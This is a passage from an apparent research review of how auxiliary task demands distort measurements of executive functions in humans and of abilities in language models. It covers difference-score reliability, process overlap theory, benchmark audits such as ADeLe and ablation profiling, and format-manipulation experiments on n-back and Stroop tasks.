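Subtracting one score from the other removes the variance they share but not their errors, which are independent. If each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is error, and the two scores correlate at 0.8, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The two errors add up to 0.2, which is half of that variance.

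The reliability of a difference score depends heavily on the correlation between the two scores. For the scores in the worked example, it would be 0.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.33 at a correlation of 0.85. Real tasks can be worse. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, response times in the separate Stroop conditions had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but scores derived from the differences between conditions had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* notes that this outcome isn't inevitable. A difference score can be reliable enough if people truly differ in the size of the effect.

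Subtracting one score from another is also the standard way to remove auxiliary demands in tests of both people and AI systems. But it removes most of the stable differences between people, so a score that isolates one ability better is often noisier.

Noise then weakens the correlations between tasks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

If both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe only half of the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues reversed this formula to estimate the correlations between their tasks without noise. The correlation between the stop-signal task and the go/no-go task, in which people press a key for most letters but not for one, rose from 0.52 to 0.90. The correlation between the stop-signal task and the Stroop difference went from −0.06 to −0.11. The researchers offer the corrected figures as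 an illustration, and the data come from only about 100 people. Still, the results suggest that noise can't be the whole explanation. It may hide a close link between the two tasks that involve withholding a key press, but not a positive link between either of them and the Stroop task.

Gärtner and Strobel's data support the same conclusion. Their antisaccade and shape-matching scores were highly reliable (0.93 and 0.98) but correlated at only 0.12.

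Raw times correlate more strongly between tasks than difference scores do, but this is weak evidence that they measure inhibition, because people who are quick at one task tend to be quick at most tasks. In the Dresden study, raw times on the conflicting trials of the Stroop and flanker tasks correlated at 0.61, while the difference scores correlated at 0.03. Changing the tasks is a more promising approach. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions that push participants to process the conflicting information, and two of these gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

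### Speed of information uptake

If general speed can make raw times correlate, it might also explain the common executive factor. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, tested this with 148 people aged 18 to 60. The participants took nine executive tasks, three each for inhibition, updating and shifting. In three simple decision tasks, they also judged which side of the screen a plus sign was on, whether a digit had been among five just shown, and whether two letters had the same name.

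The researchers scored all twelve tasks with the drift–diffusion model, a mathematical account of quick choices between two options. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. Other parameters represent how much evidence the person requires before answering and how long they take to see the stimulus and press a key. Because the model uses the times of both right and wrong answers, it also avoids the mix of time and accuracy scores used in the 2000 study by Miyake and colleagues.

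With conventional scores, Löffler and colleagues could reproduce the three factors only by using raw times for inhibition, because the difference scores for the inhibition tasks shared no significant variance. They then used drift rates from the harder condition of each task, and the three factors correlated at 0.75 to 0.89. A single common factor accounted for these correlations, leaving no significant variance specific to inhibition, updating or shifting.

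They then added a speed factor based on the three simple tasks. It predicted the common executive factor with a weight of 1.00, leaving variance indistinguishable from zero. In this sample, the people who did well across the executive tasks were those who took in information quickly.

Löffler and colleagues draw three possible conclusions: people may not differ in specifically executive abilities, the abilities may need splitting into narrower ones, or the standard tasks may be unable to measure them. They find the first hard to believe, partly because very poor inhibition is associated with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. They call for better tasks and better mathematical models.

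The result is a serious problem for the tasks, but weaker evidence about the abilities. The drift rates came from the harder conditions alone, so they were bound to contain a lot of general speed. The team tried subtracting drift rates between conditions, but the differences were too unreliable to analyse. The final model also fitted slightly worse than is usually accepted. In addition, the standard drift–diffusion model is a poor match for inhibition tasks, where people often make fast errors on conflicting trials.

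The speed tasks may be impure as well. Remembering five digits and comparing a new one with them takes some working memory, and anyone doing a timed task has to keep its goal in mind. A perfect correlation between two factors means that they rank people identically, but it doesn't show which ability is responsible.

Löffler and colleagues also discuss a rival result from Draheim and colleagues, who built inhibition tasks that adjust to each person, for example by shortening how long a stimulus stays on screen after good performance. These tasks all had reliabilities of at least 0.86, and most of them correlated substantially. They formed an attention-control factor that processing speed did not explain, which is what the first reading of the inhibition results predicts for better tasks. However, Draheim and colleagues measured speed by having people compare patterns, and Löffler and colleagues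 think their own simple decision tasks might have explained more of the factor.

### Process overlap theory

Both sides of the dispute over speed assume that a common factor must correspond to something in the mind, either general control or rapid uptake of information. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway rejected that assumption in 2016. Their process overlap theory concerns the general factor of intelligence (*g*), which summarises how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to the common executive factor.

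According to the theory, every test item draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial processing, and others are executive processes that many kinds of item require. No single process is involved in every item. Tests correlate because the processes they draw on overlap, and the common factor results from these correlations rather than causing them.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take three unrelated processes, A, B and C, and three tasks that each depend equally on two of them:

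- Task 1 = A + B
- Task 2 = B + C
- Task 3 = A + C

Every pair of tasks shares one process, so every pair correlates at 0.50. A factor analysis gives each task a loading of 0.71, and the factor explains half of the variance, even though no ability is common to all three tasks. The figures are the same for the three shifting tasks that had two skills in common, one of them fast key-pressing. Because the correlations are identical, the analysis cannot distinguish the two cases.

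The idea goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who made a similar argument about intelligence in 1916. Thomson left his mental "bonds" unspecified, whereas Kovacs and Conway take their processes from research on working memory. They also use a partly multiplicative item response model. In simplified form:

probability of a correct answer = f(executive ability − executive difficulty) × f(specific ability − specific difficulty)

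Here f turns any number into a probability, and each ability is the sum of the processes the item uses in that domain. Strengths can therefore make up for weaknesses within a domain but not across domains.

Conway and colleagues tested the logic by simulating 1,000 people, each with 200 unrelated processes, 50 each in the reasoning, verbal, spatial and executive domains. They then generated answers to nine tests of 100 items each. An average reasoning item drew on 14 executive processes and 6 reasoning processes, while an average verbal or spatial item drew on 6 executive processes and 14 of its own kind. A standard model with a general factor at the top fitted the scores almost perfectly across 200 runs, even though the simulation contained no general ability.

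This proves that a well-fitting common factor need not be an ability. It does not show that *g* or the common executive factor arises this way, because models with a real general ability can reproduce the same correlations. But the theory predicts that different executive processes should each explain a part of *g* that the others don't, which could distinguish it from those models. When Conway and colleagues re-analysed three earlier datasets, only one measure of executive function explained a unique part of *g*. They largely blame weaknesses in the earlier studies, which is plausible given how impure the tasks are, but the prediction still lacks support in data from real test takers.

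### The case for unity and diversity

The common-factor model has no inhibition factor, so its defenders don't see the missing factor as a problem. They argue that inhibition tasks share the general ability to keep a goal in mind. Gärtner and Strobel reply that their own six tasks should then at least have shared that ability, but they found no factor that covered all six.

The defenders have new evidence on speed from a larger sample. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions Across Adolescence* (Karhadkar, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 797 twins in Colorado who were tested at 16 or 17 and again at about 29. Speed correlated with the common executive factor at 0.68 in adolescence and 0.67 in adulthood. Both correlations are high, but their confidence intervals extend no higher than 0.75, far below the perfect relationship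 that Löffler and colleagues found. Common executive ability in adolescence also predicted a small part of adult speed that adolescent speed did not, but adolescent speed added nothing to the prediction of adult executive ability.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured speed differently. The twins matched strings of characters, did simple sums and copied symbols from a key, whereas the participants in the 2024 study made single quick decisions. The studies also scored the executive tasks differently. Karhadkar and colleagues used difference scores for the Stroop and shifting tasks, which remove much of a person's general speed before the analysis begins. This makes a link with speed harder to find, whereas using raw drift rates makes one easier to find. In a fair test, the same people would do both kinds of speed task, and their executive tasks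 would be scored both ways.

Freis, Morrison and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood*, call the common-factor model well replicated, which is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of about 42% in the simulated adult samples. The common factor has been very stable in the Colorado twins, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two ages. But several of the supporting papers analyse these same twins, so they provide less independent confirmation than separate samples would.

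The twin data also indicate that genetic differences account for 98% of the variation in the common factor at age 17 and 89% at age 29. These figures make it unlikely that the factor is a statistical accident, but they can't show that it is a single ability. If process overlap theory is right, the factor is an index of many processes, and it would be just as stable and heritable if those processes were.

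## Audits of what existing AI benchmarks demand

Psychologists have argued for decades over a small set of laboratory tasks, whereas AI benchmarks are far more numerous and each gets far less scrutiny. Six conferences alone published at least 445 benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. To find out what benchmarks demand, researchers have read the papers that introduce them, labelled individual items, and disabled parts of a model to see which scores fall.

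### Expert review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* presents a systematic review of 445 benchmark papers. The team started with 46,114 conference papers and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A group of 29 experts divided these among themselves and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded how the paper defines the target ability (the "phenomenon," in the review's terms), how the task and scoring work, and what the benchmark's designers conclude from the results. Two reviewers did this separately for a random sample of 46 papers.

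| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines the target ability | 78.2% | 54% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 49% |
| The target ability has several components | 61.2% | 59% |
| Some or all answers need a structured format | 21.1% | 72% (all format questions) |
| The designers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |

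If a paper doesn't define the target ability, nobody can tell which demands are auxiliary. If the ability has several components, a single total doesn't show which of them a model failed on. Most designers of such benchmarks score the components separately (261 of the 307 for which the reviewers gave a yes or no), but each score can still depend on other abilities. Structured formats add another demand, since a model that works out the right answer but misplaces a bracket in JSON, a strict notation for data, may get no credit.

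However, the reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper defines its target ability. They gave the same answer for 54% of the papers, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the 78.2% in the first row is very uncertain. The share of contested definitions is also uncertain, because the main text gives 47.8% but the counts in the appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) come to 53%. The figure for answer formats is more reliable, since a format is easier to recognise than a definition.

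The review advises designers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", which in practice means testing auxiliary demands separately. If a reasoning benchmark requires facts about the world, its designers should ask models for those facts directly, then adjust the scores so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning when it only lacked a fact. If the benchmark requires a strict format, they should test formatting alone and let models try again after a formatting error. If a second language model extracts the final answers from longer responses, they should check its accuracy, because its mistakes would otherwise count against the model under test. They should also check whether failures correlate with an auxiliary demand.

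GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Its creators attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. The creators gave their own model a calculator. The review recommends building a calculator into the benchmark, because otherwise a model tested with one has an advantage over a model tested without one. A model could answer with an expression such as (12 − 5) × 3, and the scoring program would calculate the result.

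The reviewers coded papers and did not run any models, so they could identify an added demand but not measure its effect. They counted a required format the same way whether it halved a model's score or left it unchanged. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released but did not publish at one of the six conferences.

### Labelling the demands of each item

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rated the items themselves. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales:

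| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday knowledge; applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
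| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in books and tests); volume (how long a competent person needs to read and complete it) |

A further label, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. For a question with four options it is 75%.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tied each level to how few people would answer correctly. For an item at level 3, a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who gets it right, but a group of 100 often would not. This is only a rule of thumb, and they leave proper calibration to future work. For now, the claim that a 4 in logic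 is as demanding as a 4 in social science depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the scales.

A logic puzzle shows what the labels record. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.) Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds. Several other labels could change while the logic stayed at 4:

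- As an open question, the puzzle has an unguessability near 100%. With four answer options, this would fall to 75%.
- If the same puzzle has appeared in many textbooks, its atypicality is low, and a model may simply remember the answer.
- If a designer put ten such puzzles into one item and required all ten answers, the volume would rise, and so would the chance of a slip.
- If the letters stood for classes of drugs and the solver had to know which drug belongs to which class, the item would also demand knowledge of applied science.

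For each scale, a rubric describes the ability and every level, with three example items per level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 labels. As a check, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three raters per item. They discussed items whose ratings differed by two or more levels and decided the rest by majority.

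GPT-4o's agreement with these human ratings averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected from random ratings. The index is lenient because two raters who differed by one level on every item would still score above 0.8. The labels can probably separate low demands from high ones, but a difference of one level on a single item means little.

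### Benchmarks that miss their targets

A benchmark's demand profile is the distribution of its items' levels on each scale. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a good profile. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its items have an average level of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they vary in difficulty. It is specific if the average is below 2 on every scale it is not meant to measure.

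None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Five were sensitive to at least one ability they claim to measure. Nine were sensitive only to other demands, and six to nothing at all. Some examples:

| Benchmark | Claims to measure | Is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |
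| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| TempReason | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT (college admission) | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analytical skills | Atypicality |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also scanning and identifying relevant information |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences |

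In MedCalcBench, a model must extract a patient's details from the text before calculating anything. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark largely measures whether a model can process that information.

These verdicts depend partly on where the researchers set the thresholds. ChemLLMBench, a chemistry benchmark, counts as insensitive to knowledge of natural science even though its items demand a lot of it, probably because the demand varies too little from item to item. Such a benchmark can't show the level of chemistry at which a model starts to fail. The researchers also had to match each benchmark's stated aims to their own scales, and another team might have matched some of them differently.

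Demand profiles can also explain puzzling results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, took four benchmarks commonly described as tests of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH (olympiad problems), 59.1% on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy OlymMATH problems, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. The profiles suggest that this is because GPQA also demands a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science.

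### From demand labels to ability estimates

Because abilities and demands are measured on the same scales, researchers can compare them directly. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities. The system will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low, and improving the other three would not help.

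These abilities would be simple to measure with pure items, which have a demand on one scale and 0 on all the others. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that such items are hard to find and that using only them would mean discarding most of the collection. Covering every combination of levels is also impossible, since by their count it would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion.

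As a compromise, the researchers select items in which the target demand dominates. To test logic at level 4, they keep the items with a 4 for logic and nothing higher than 4 on any other scale. The puzzle about A and E qualifies, but a legal question with a 4 for logic and a 5 for social science does not, because a model might fail it for lack of knowledge. They repeat this at every level, fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve passes 50%.

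When the test is of how well Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct knows natural science, this selection keeps 3,785 of the 16,108 items. The curve passes 50% at level 4.3, so the model has slightly better than even odds on level 4 items. Its plain accuracy on the same items is 62%, but that figure depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Including every level 5 item 500 times would lower accuracy to below 40% without changing the success rate at each level, and therefore without changing the estimated ability.

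Unlike factor analysis, the method also needs results from only one model, so its estimates don't depend on which other models are included. Zhou and colleagues point to two factor analyses of language models published within months of each other. One found three factors, while the other found a single general factor.

An item with one dominant demand can still be impure, because the rule allows ties. An item with a 4 for logic may also have a 4 for abstraction and critical thinking. Such combinations are common because abstraction correlates strongly with both across the 20 benchmarks. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of the three demands and must meet all of them, it will solve the item only 51% of the time. Its curve for logic will then pass 50% near level 4, even though its logic succeeds in 80% of cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on these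 correlations and may become less accurate as items become less pure.

Designers can also use the labels to build new tests, by searching existing benchmarks for items that cover the full range of levels on the target scale and stay low on the others. Even a benchmark that models have mostly mastered may contain suitable items. This reduces impurity only as far as the labels are right, and there may be few items to choose from for some abilities, such as spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, which most benchmarks in the collection hardly test.

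### Predicting success on new items

If the labels describe what items demand, they should help predict which items a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they trained a random forest, a statistical predictor that combines many decision trees. It received only an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, not the question itself.

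The predictor's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained on the full text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but slightly worse, at 0.79, on the tasks left out.

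This is good evidence that the labels capture real properties of the items, including those in unfamiliar tests. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures the ability it is named after, because labels that mostly tracked general difficulty could also predict failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute an important part of the predictability to atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is an ability. Their collection also has few items at level 5, so their ability estimates above 5 for the strongest models are extrapolations.

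### Disabling parts of a model

A label describes what an item seems to require, but a model may solve the item in some other way. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). They considered ten abilities: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, common sense about causes, recall of a given passage, recall of stored knowledge, and understanding how things in a text are related.

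For each ability, the procedure had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a diagnostic set of 2,000 questions, each with four answer options.
2. The researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered for these questions. They multiplied its value by the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as the parameter changes. The size of the product approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero.
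3. They set the top 1.024% of the parameters to zero. This was the smallest share in their trials that had a clear effect on the ability without doing needless damage elsewhere.
4. They ran the original and the altered model on ten well-known benchmarks and compared the scores.

They altered only the layers that process each word or word fragment separately, not the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. When they altered all layers, the generated text became repetitive and incoherent, and one model's GSM8K score fell from 77% to about 10%.

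The Ability Impact Score expresses the loss as a share of what the model had achieved beyond guessing:

impact = (original score − score after disabling) / (original score − score from guessing)

On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives an expected score of 25%. If disabling an ability lowers a model's score from 75% to 70%, the impact is the 5-point drop divided by the 50 points the model originally scored above chance, or 0.10. An impact of 0 means that the score didn't change, and a negative impact means that it improved.

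Every benchmark in the study depended on more than one ability, and the ability in its name was often not the most important. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study's main model, performance on GSM8K depended most on recalling stored knowledge and understanding relationships, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal reasoning and common sense about causes, and only modestly on deduction. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, depended on nearly all ten abilities.

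Some impact scores were negative. On LogiQA, for example, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points when the researchers disabled stored knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that this knowledge leads the model to choose plausible answers that do not follow from the premises. That is possible, but a change this small could also be due to chance.

### Why disabling an ability is hard to interpret

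The method works only if the disabled parameters belong mainly to one ability, and the study's own figures cast doubt on this. Disabling "quantitative reasoning" lowered the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and the score on Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Factual questions surely don't need six times as much quantitative reasoning as maths problems, so the disabled parameters must also support other abilities.

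Such overlap is hard to avoid. The researchers ranked the parameters separately for each ability, so the same parameter could be near the top of several lists. The diagnostic sets make overlap more likely because all ten consist of four-option questions by the same author. Parameters that help a model read such questions and choose an option will matter for every set, much as key-pressing speed can affect every task in a group that uses the same two keys.

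Ten specialists looked at a sample of questions from the diagnostic sets and picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, though only 74% of the time for one ability. This shows that the questions appear to experts to test the intended ability, but not that they require only that ability. The quantitative set, for instance, uses word problems with irrelevant numbers added, so a model also has to read carefully and ignore distractions.

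A low impact score doesn't prove that a benchmark can be solved without an ability, either. With "quantitative reasoning" disabled, the model still solved 74% of the GSM8K problems, so its remaining parameters were evidently enough to do arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also compared the profiles of the three models on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Similarity ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. They count anything above 0.5 as broadly consistent, but under their formula two sets of ten random scores would usually exceed 0.5 as well. The result therefore does little to show that the profiles reflect the benchmarks rather than the particular models.

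### What the audits agree on

All three teams examined GSM8K and found that it tests several abilities, but they disagree about the mix. The expert review lists reading, logic and arithmetic. In the labels by Zhou and colleagues, a typical problem has a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for logic and low levels for everything else, including knowledge. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that recall of stored knowledge was among the most important abilities.

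The last two results can both be true, because one rates how difficult a demand is and the other measures how much a model depends on it. A problem about two dozen eggs requires the solver to know that a dozen is twelve. Almost everyone knows this, so the demand level is low, but a model that lost the fact would fail. Given the doubts about the disabled parameters, however, the labels are probably the better guide to what GSM8K requires.

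The audits agree more closely on tests of logic. Zhou and colleagues found that neither the Civil Service Examination nor the LSAT was sensitive to logical reasoning, and Kim and colleagues found that LogiQA depended more on other abilities than on deduction. One team studied the test items and the other studied the inside of a model, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. A score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about logical reasoning in particular.

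The audits provide much less evidence about how many points models lose because of an auxiliary demand. The reviewers ran no models, and the demand labels are only correlated with success. Kim and colleagues intervened on the model, but they could not change one ability without affecting others. Changing the items is easier, because a researcher can rewrite a question to change one demand while keeping the rest nearly the same.

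## Experiments that change one demand at a time

The most direct way to measure the effect of an auxiliary demand is to give a model two versions of a task that need the same target ability but differ in that demand. If the score changes between versions, the demand affects performance.

The size of the gain from an easier version depends on the model as well as the task. Suppose a task requires an auxiliary step and a target step, and the easier version raises success on the auxiliary step from 60% to 95%. A model that succeeds at the target step 80% of the time will go from 48% to 76% overall, a gain of 28 points, while a model that succeeds at it 30% of the time will go from 18% to 28.5%, a gain of 10.5 points. The gain also means little if the easier version changes the ability being tested or makes guessing easier, and most disputes about these experiments concern one of those two problems.

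### The same knowledge in two formats

Hu and Frank took the method from developmental psychology, where young children often fail a task but pass a simpler version of it. They predicted that less capable language models, like younger children, would lose more from added demands. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four abilities:

| Ability | Lower-demand version | Higher-demand version |
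|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (completing a matrix of digits) | Compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Have the model write the answer |
| Word prediction | Measure the probability of a passage's actual last word | Measure it after asking which word is most likely to come next |
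| Grammar | Check which of two sentences the model finds more probable | Ask whether sentence 1 or 2 is more correct |

In one reflective item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

The lower-demand versions generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The relationship between gap and model size was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning. The Pythia models were an exception. Their gap stayed fairly flat on several tasks, perhaps because their developers had trained them on far less text. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training, on analogies and word prediction. For both abilities, the model showed competence earlier in training when tested in the easier format. The point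 at which an ability seems to "emerge" therefore depends partly on the test format.

Guessing complicates the two reasoning results. A model that can't solve a problem will still pick the right one of two answers half the time, but will almost never write it when given no options. The gap between the two scores will therefore close as models improve and both scores approach 100%, even if writing the answer adds no demand. Something like this happened with reflective reasoning. The small models slightly favored the correct answer over the tempting one, but strongly favored odd answers over both, which the two-way choice couldn't show.

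The language results are cleaner. Both versions of the grammar test are two-way choices, so guessing helps equally in each. The link with model size was only just significant, though (p = 0.046). Word prediction provides the strongest evidence (p = 0.005), because the researchers measured the probability of the same word both times and only added a question in front. All 13 models were base models, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the question probably added more difficulty for them than it would for a chatbot.

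The same format can also add a demand in one study and remove it in another. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that the wrong options in that study were deliberately hard to reject.

### Limited memory or a misunderstood task

In 2024, Gong, Wan and Wang gave GPT-3.5 the n-back task. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that it could hold about three items in working memory, much like a person. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), Hu and Lewis suspected that the model had instead lost track of what it was supposed to do.

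One experiment gave GPT-3.5 and seven open models the same sequences of 24 letters. Each model had to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one, as in "f and e are different", because a yes-or-no answer would not show which letter it had used. A model that names the previous letter during a 2-back test, instead of the letter two places back, is doing the 1-back task.

| Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
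|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51–57% | 36–43% |
| Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81–99% | 84–93% |

The percentages are the share of earlier letters that the models named correctly. Hu and Lewis then took one model from each group and wrote out complete sets of answers that would be right for 1-back, 2-back or 3-back. They measured the probability each model assigned to these sets under the 2-back instructions. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, even after a full worked example. Gemma 2 27B favored the 2-back answers only after the example, while Llama 3.1 70B did so from the instructions alone.

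Gemma also switched tasks, starting with 2-back but mostly doing 1-back by about halfway through the sequence. To test whether its own mistakes caused the switch, the researchers planted 1-back answers in the record of its earlier responses. The more they planted, the more the model continued with 1-back. Its 57% average is therefore a poor measure of its memory, because it includes a stretch in which the model was doing the wrong task.

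A model that names the previous letter hasn't necessarily misunderstood the task, because it might fall back on the nearest letter when it can't retrieve the one two back. Hu and Lewis got better evidence from a practice session in which they gave the models sequences of only four letters and corrected every mistake, as an experimenter would with a human participant. Qwen 1.5 14B failed to get two sequences in a row right within ten attempts. In the printed dialogue, it matched the last letter of sequences such as v, n, c, n, a pattern it had seen in a solved example, but elsewhere it kept naming the previous letter. A memory limit of three items can't explain failure on sequences this short.

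However, practice of this kind can make a test less fair for a model, even when it makes the test fairer for people. Llama 3.1 70B understood the task, but its score on 3-back fell from 93% to 62% when the short practice sequences replaced the full example.

In another version, the models recited the most recent letters before each answer. Scores rose considerably, even for the weakest models. Hu and Lewis don't treat this as a purer test, because reciting the letters replaces some of the remembering. The new format also explains the task more fully, so the improvement could come from better understanding, an easier memory task or both.

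Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all the errors. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 75% of the time on 8-back and 57% on 10-back. Worked examples of all the easier levels raised its accuracy to 80% and 72%. The model nearly always assigned the highest probability to the answers for the correct task, so it seems to have identified the task but performed it less accurately as n grew.

### The decline that remains

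Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed 15 open models the correct answers to all earlier letters, which removed the chance to drift. The task that best fitted a model's answers differed from the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder.

Performance still declined. Gong measured it with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 means chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back and 0.52 on 6-back. On 2-back, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures from a neighbouring position, but only 4% of other non-matches. These results show that preventing drift isn't enough to eliminate the decline. Hu and Lewis tested different models, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the earlier decline came from drift.

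A language model has the whole list in its input, so forgetting the letters can't explain its errors. Gong therefore looked for where the errors arise. When the models missed a real match, the components that matter most for the task usually attended to the right letter, and attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases. With lures, they mostly attended to the lure. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely separated them. The models' activity therefore encoded where the repeated letter was, but this information had little effect on their answers.

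Gong then tried two interventions. Making the important components concentrate more narrowly raised d′ by a median of at most 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the target raised d′ by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases, while erasing the same amount of randomly chosen information had no effect. Gong concludes that the models find the right letter but misread it because the other letters interfere.

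The second intervention also removes the need to select the target, though, because the experimenter locates it in advance and leaves it as the only intact earlier letter. The improvement shows that the other letters hurt performance, but difficulty selecting the target could still be part of the problem. Interference also may not count as impurity. If working memory includes resistance to distraction, as many psychologists think, the lures test part of the ability the task is meant to measure.

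### Stroop lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of coloured words and asked for the colours. The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026. With mismatched words, accuracy collapsed as the lists grew:

| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | High |
| 10 | 57% | High |
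| 20 | 22% | 76% |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

In a Stroop test that mixed color words printed in matching and mismatched colors, AI models' accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. People stay around 95% accurate even in very long sessions. These figures come from PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

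Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak executive control: the models can't keep suppressing the habit of reading. But a 40-word image also requires a model to see many small items, keep its place and produce a long answer. The study included three comparisons that help to separate these demands:

- **Reading the words.** With the same kind of image but the opposite instruction, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the models could find and report every item in order.
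- **Naming the colours of matching words.** Accuracy stayed high, though heise's *Stroop effect* mentions a dip at 40 words. This condition proves little, because a model that reads the words will give the right colours anyway.
- **Naming the colours of strings of X.** Each string was as long as a colour word. According to heise, the models made no mistakes.

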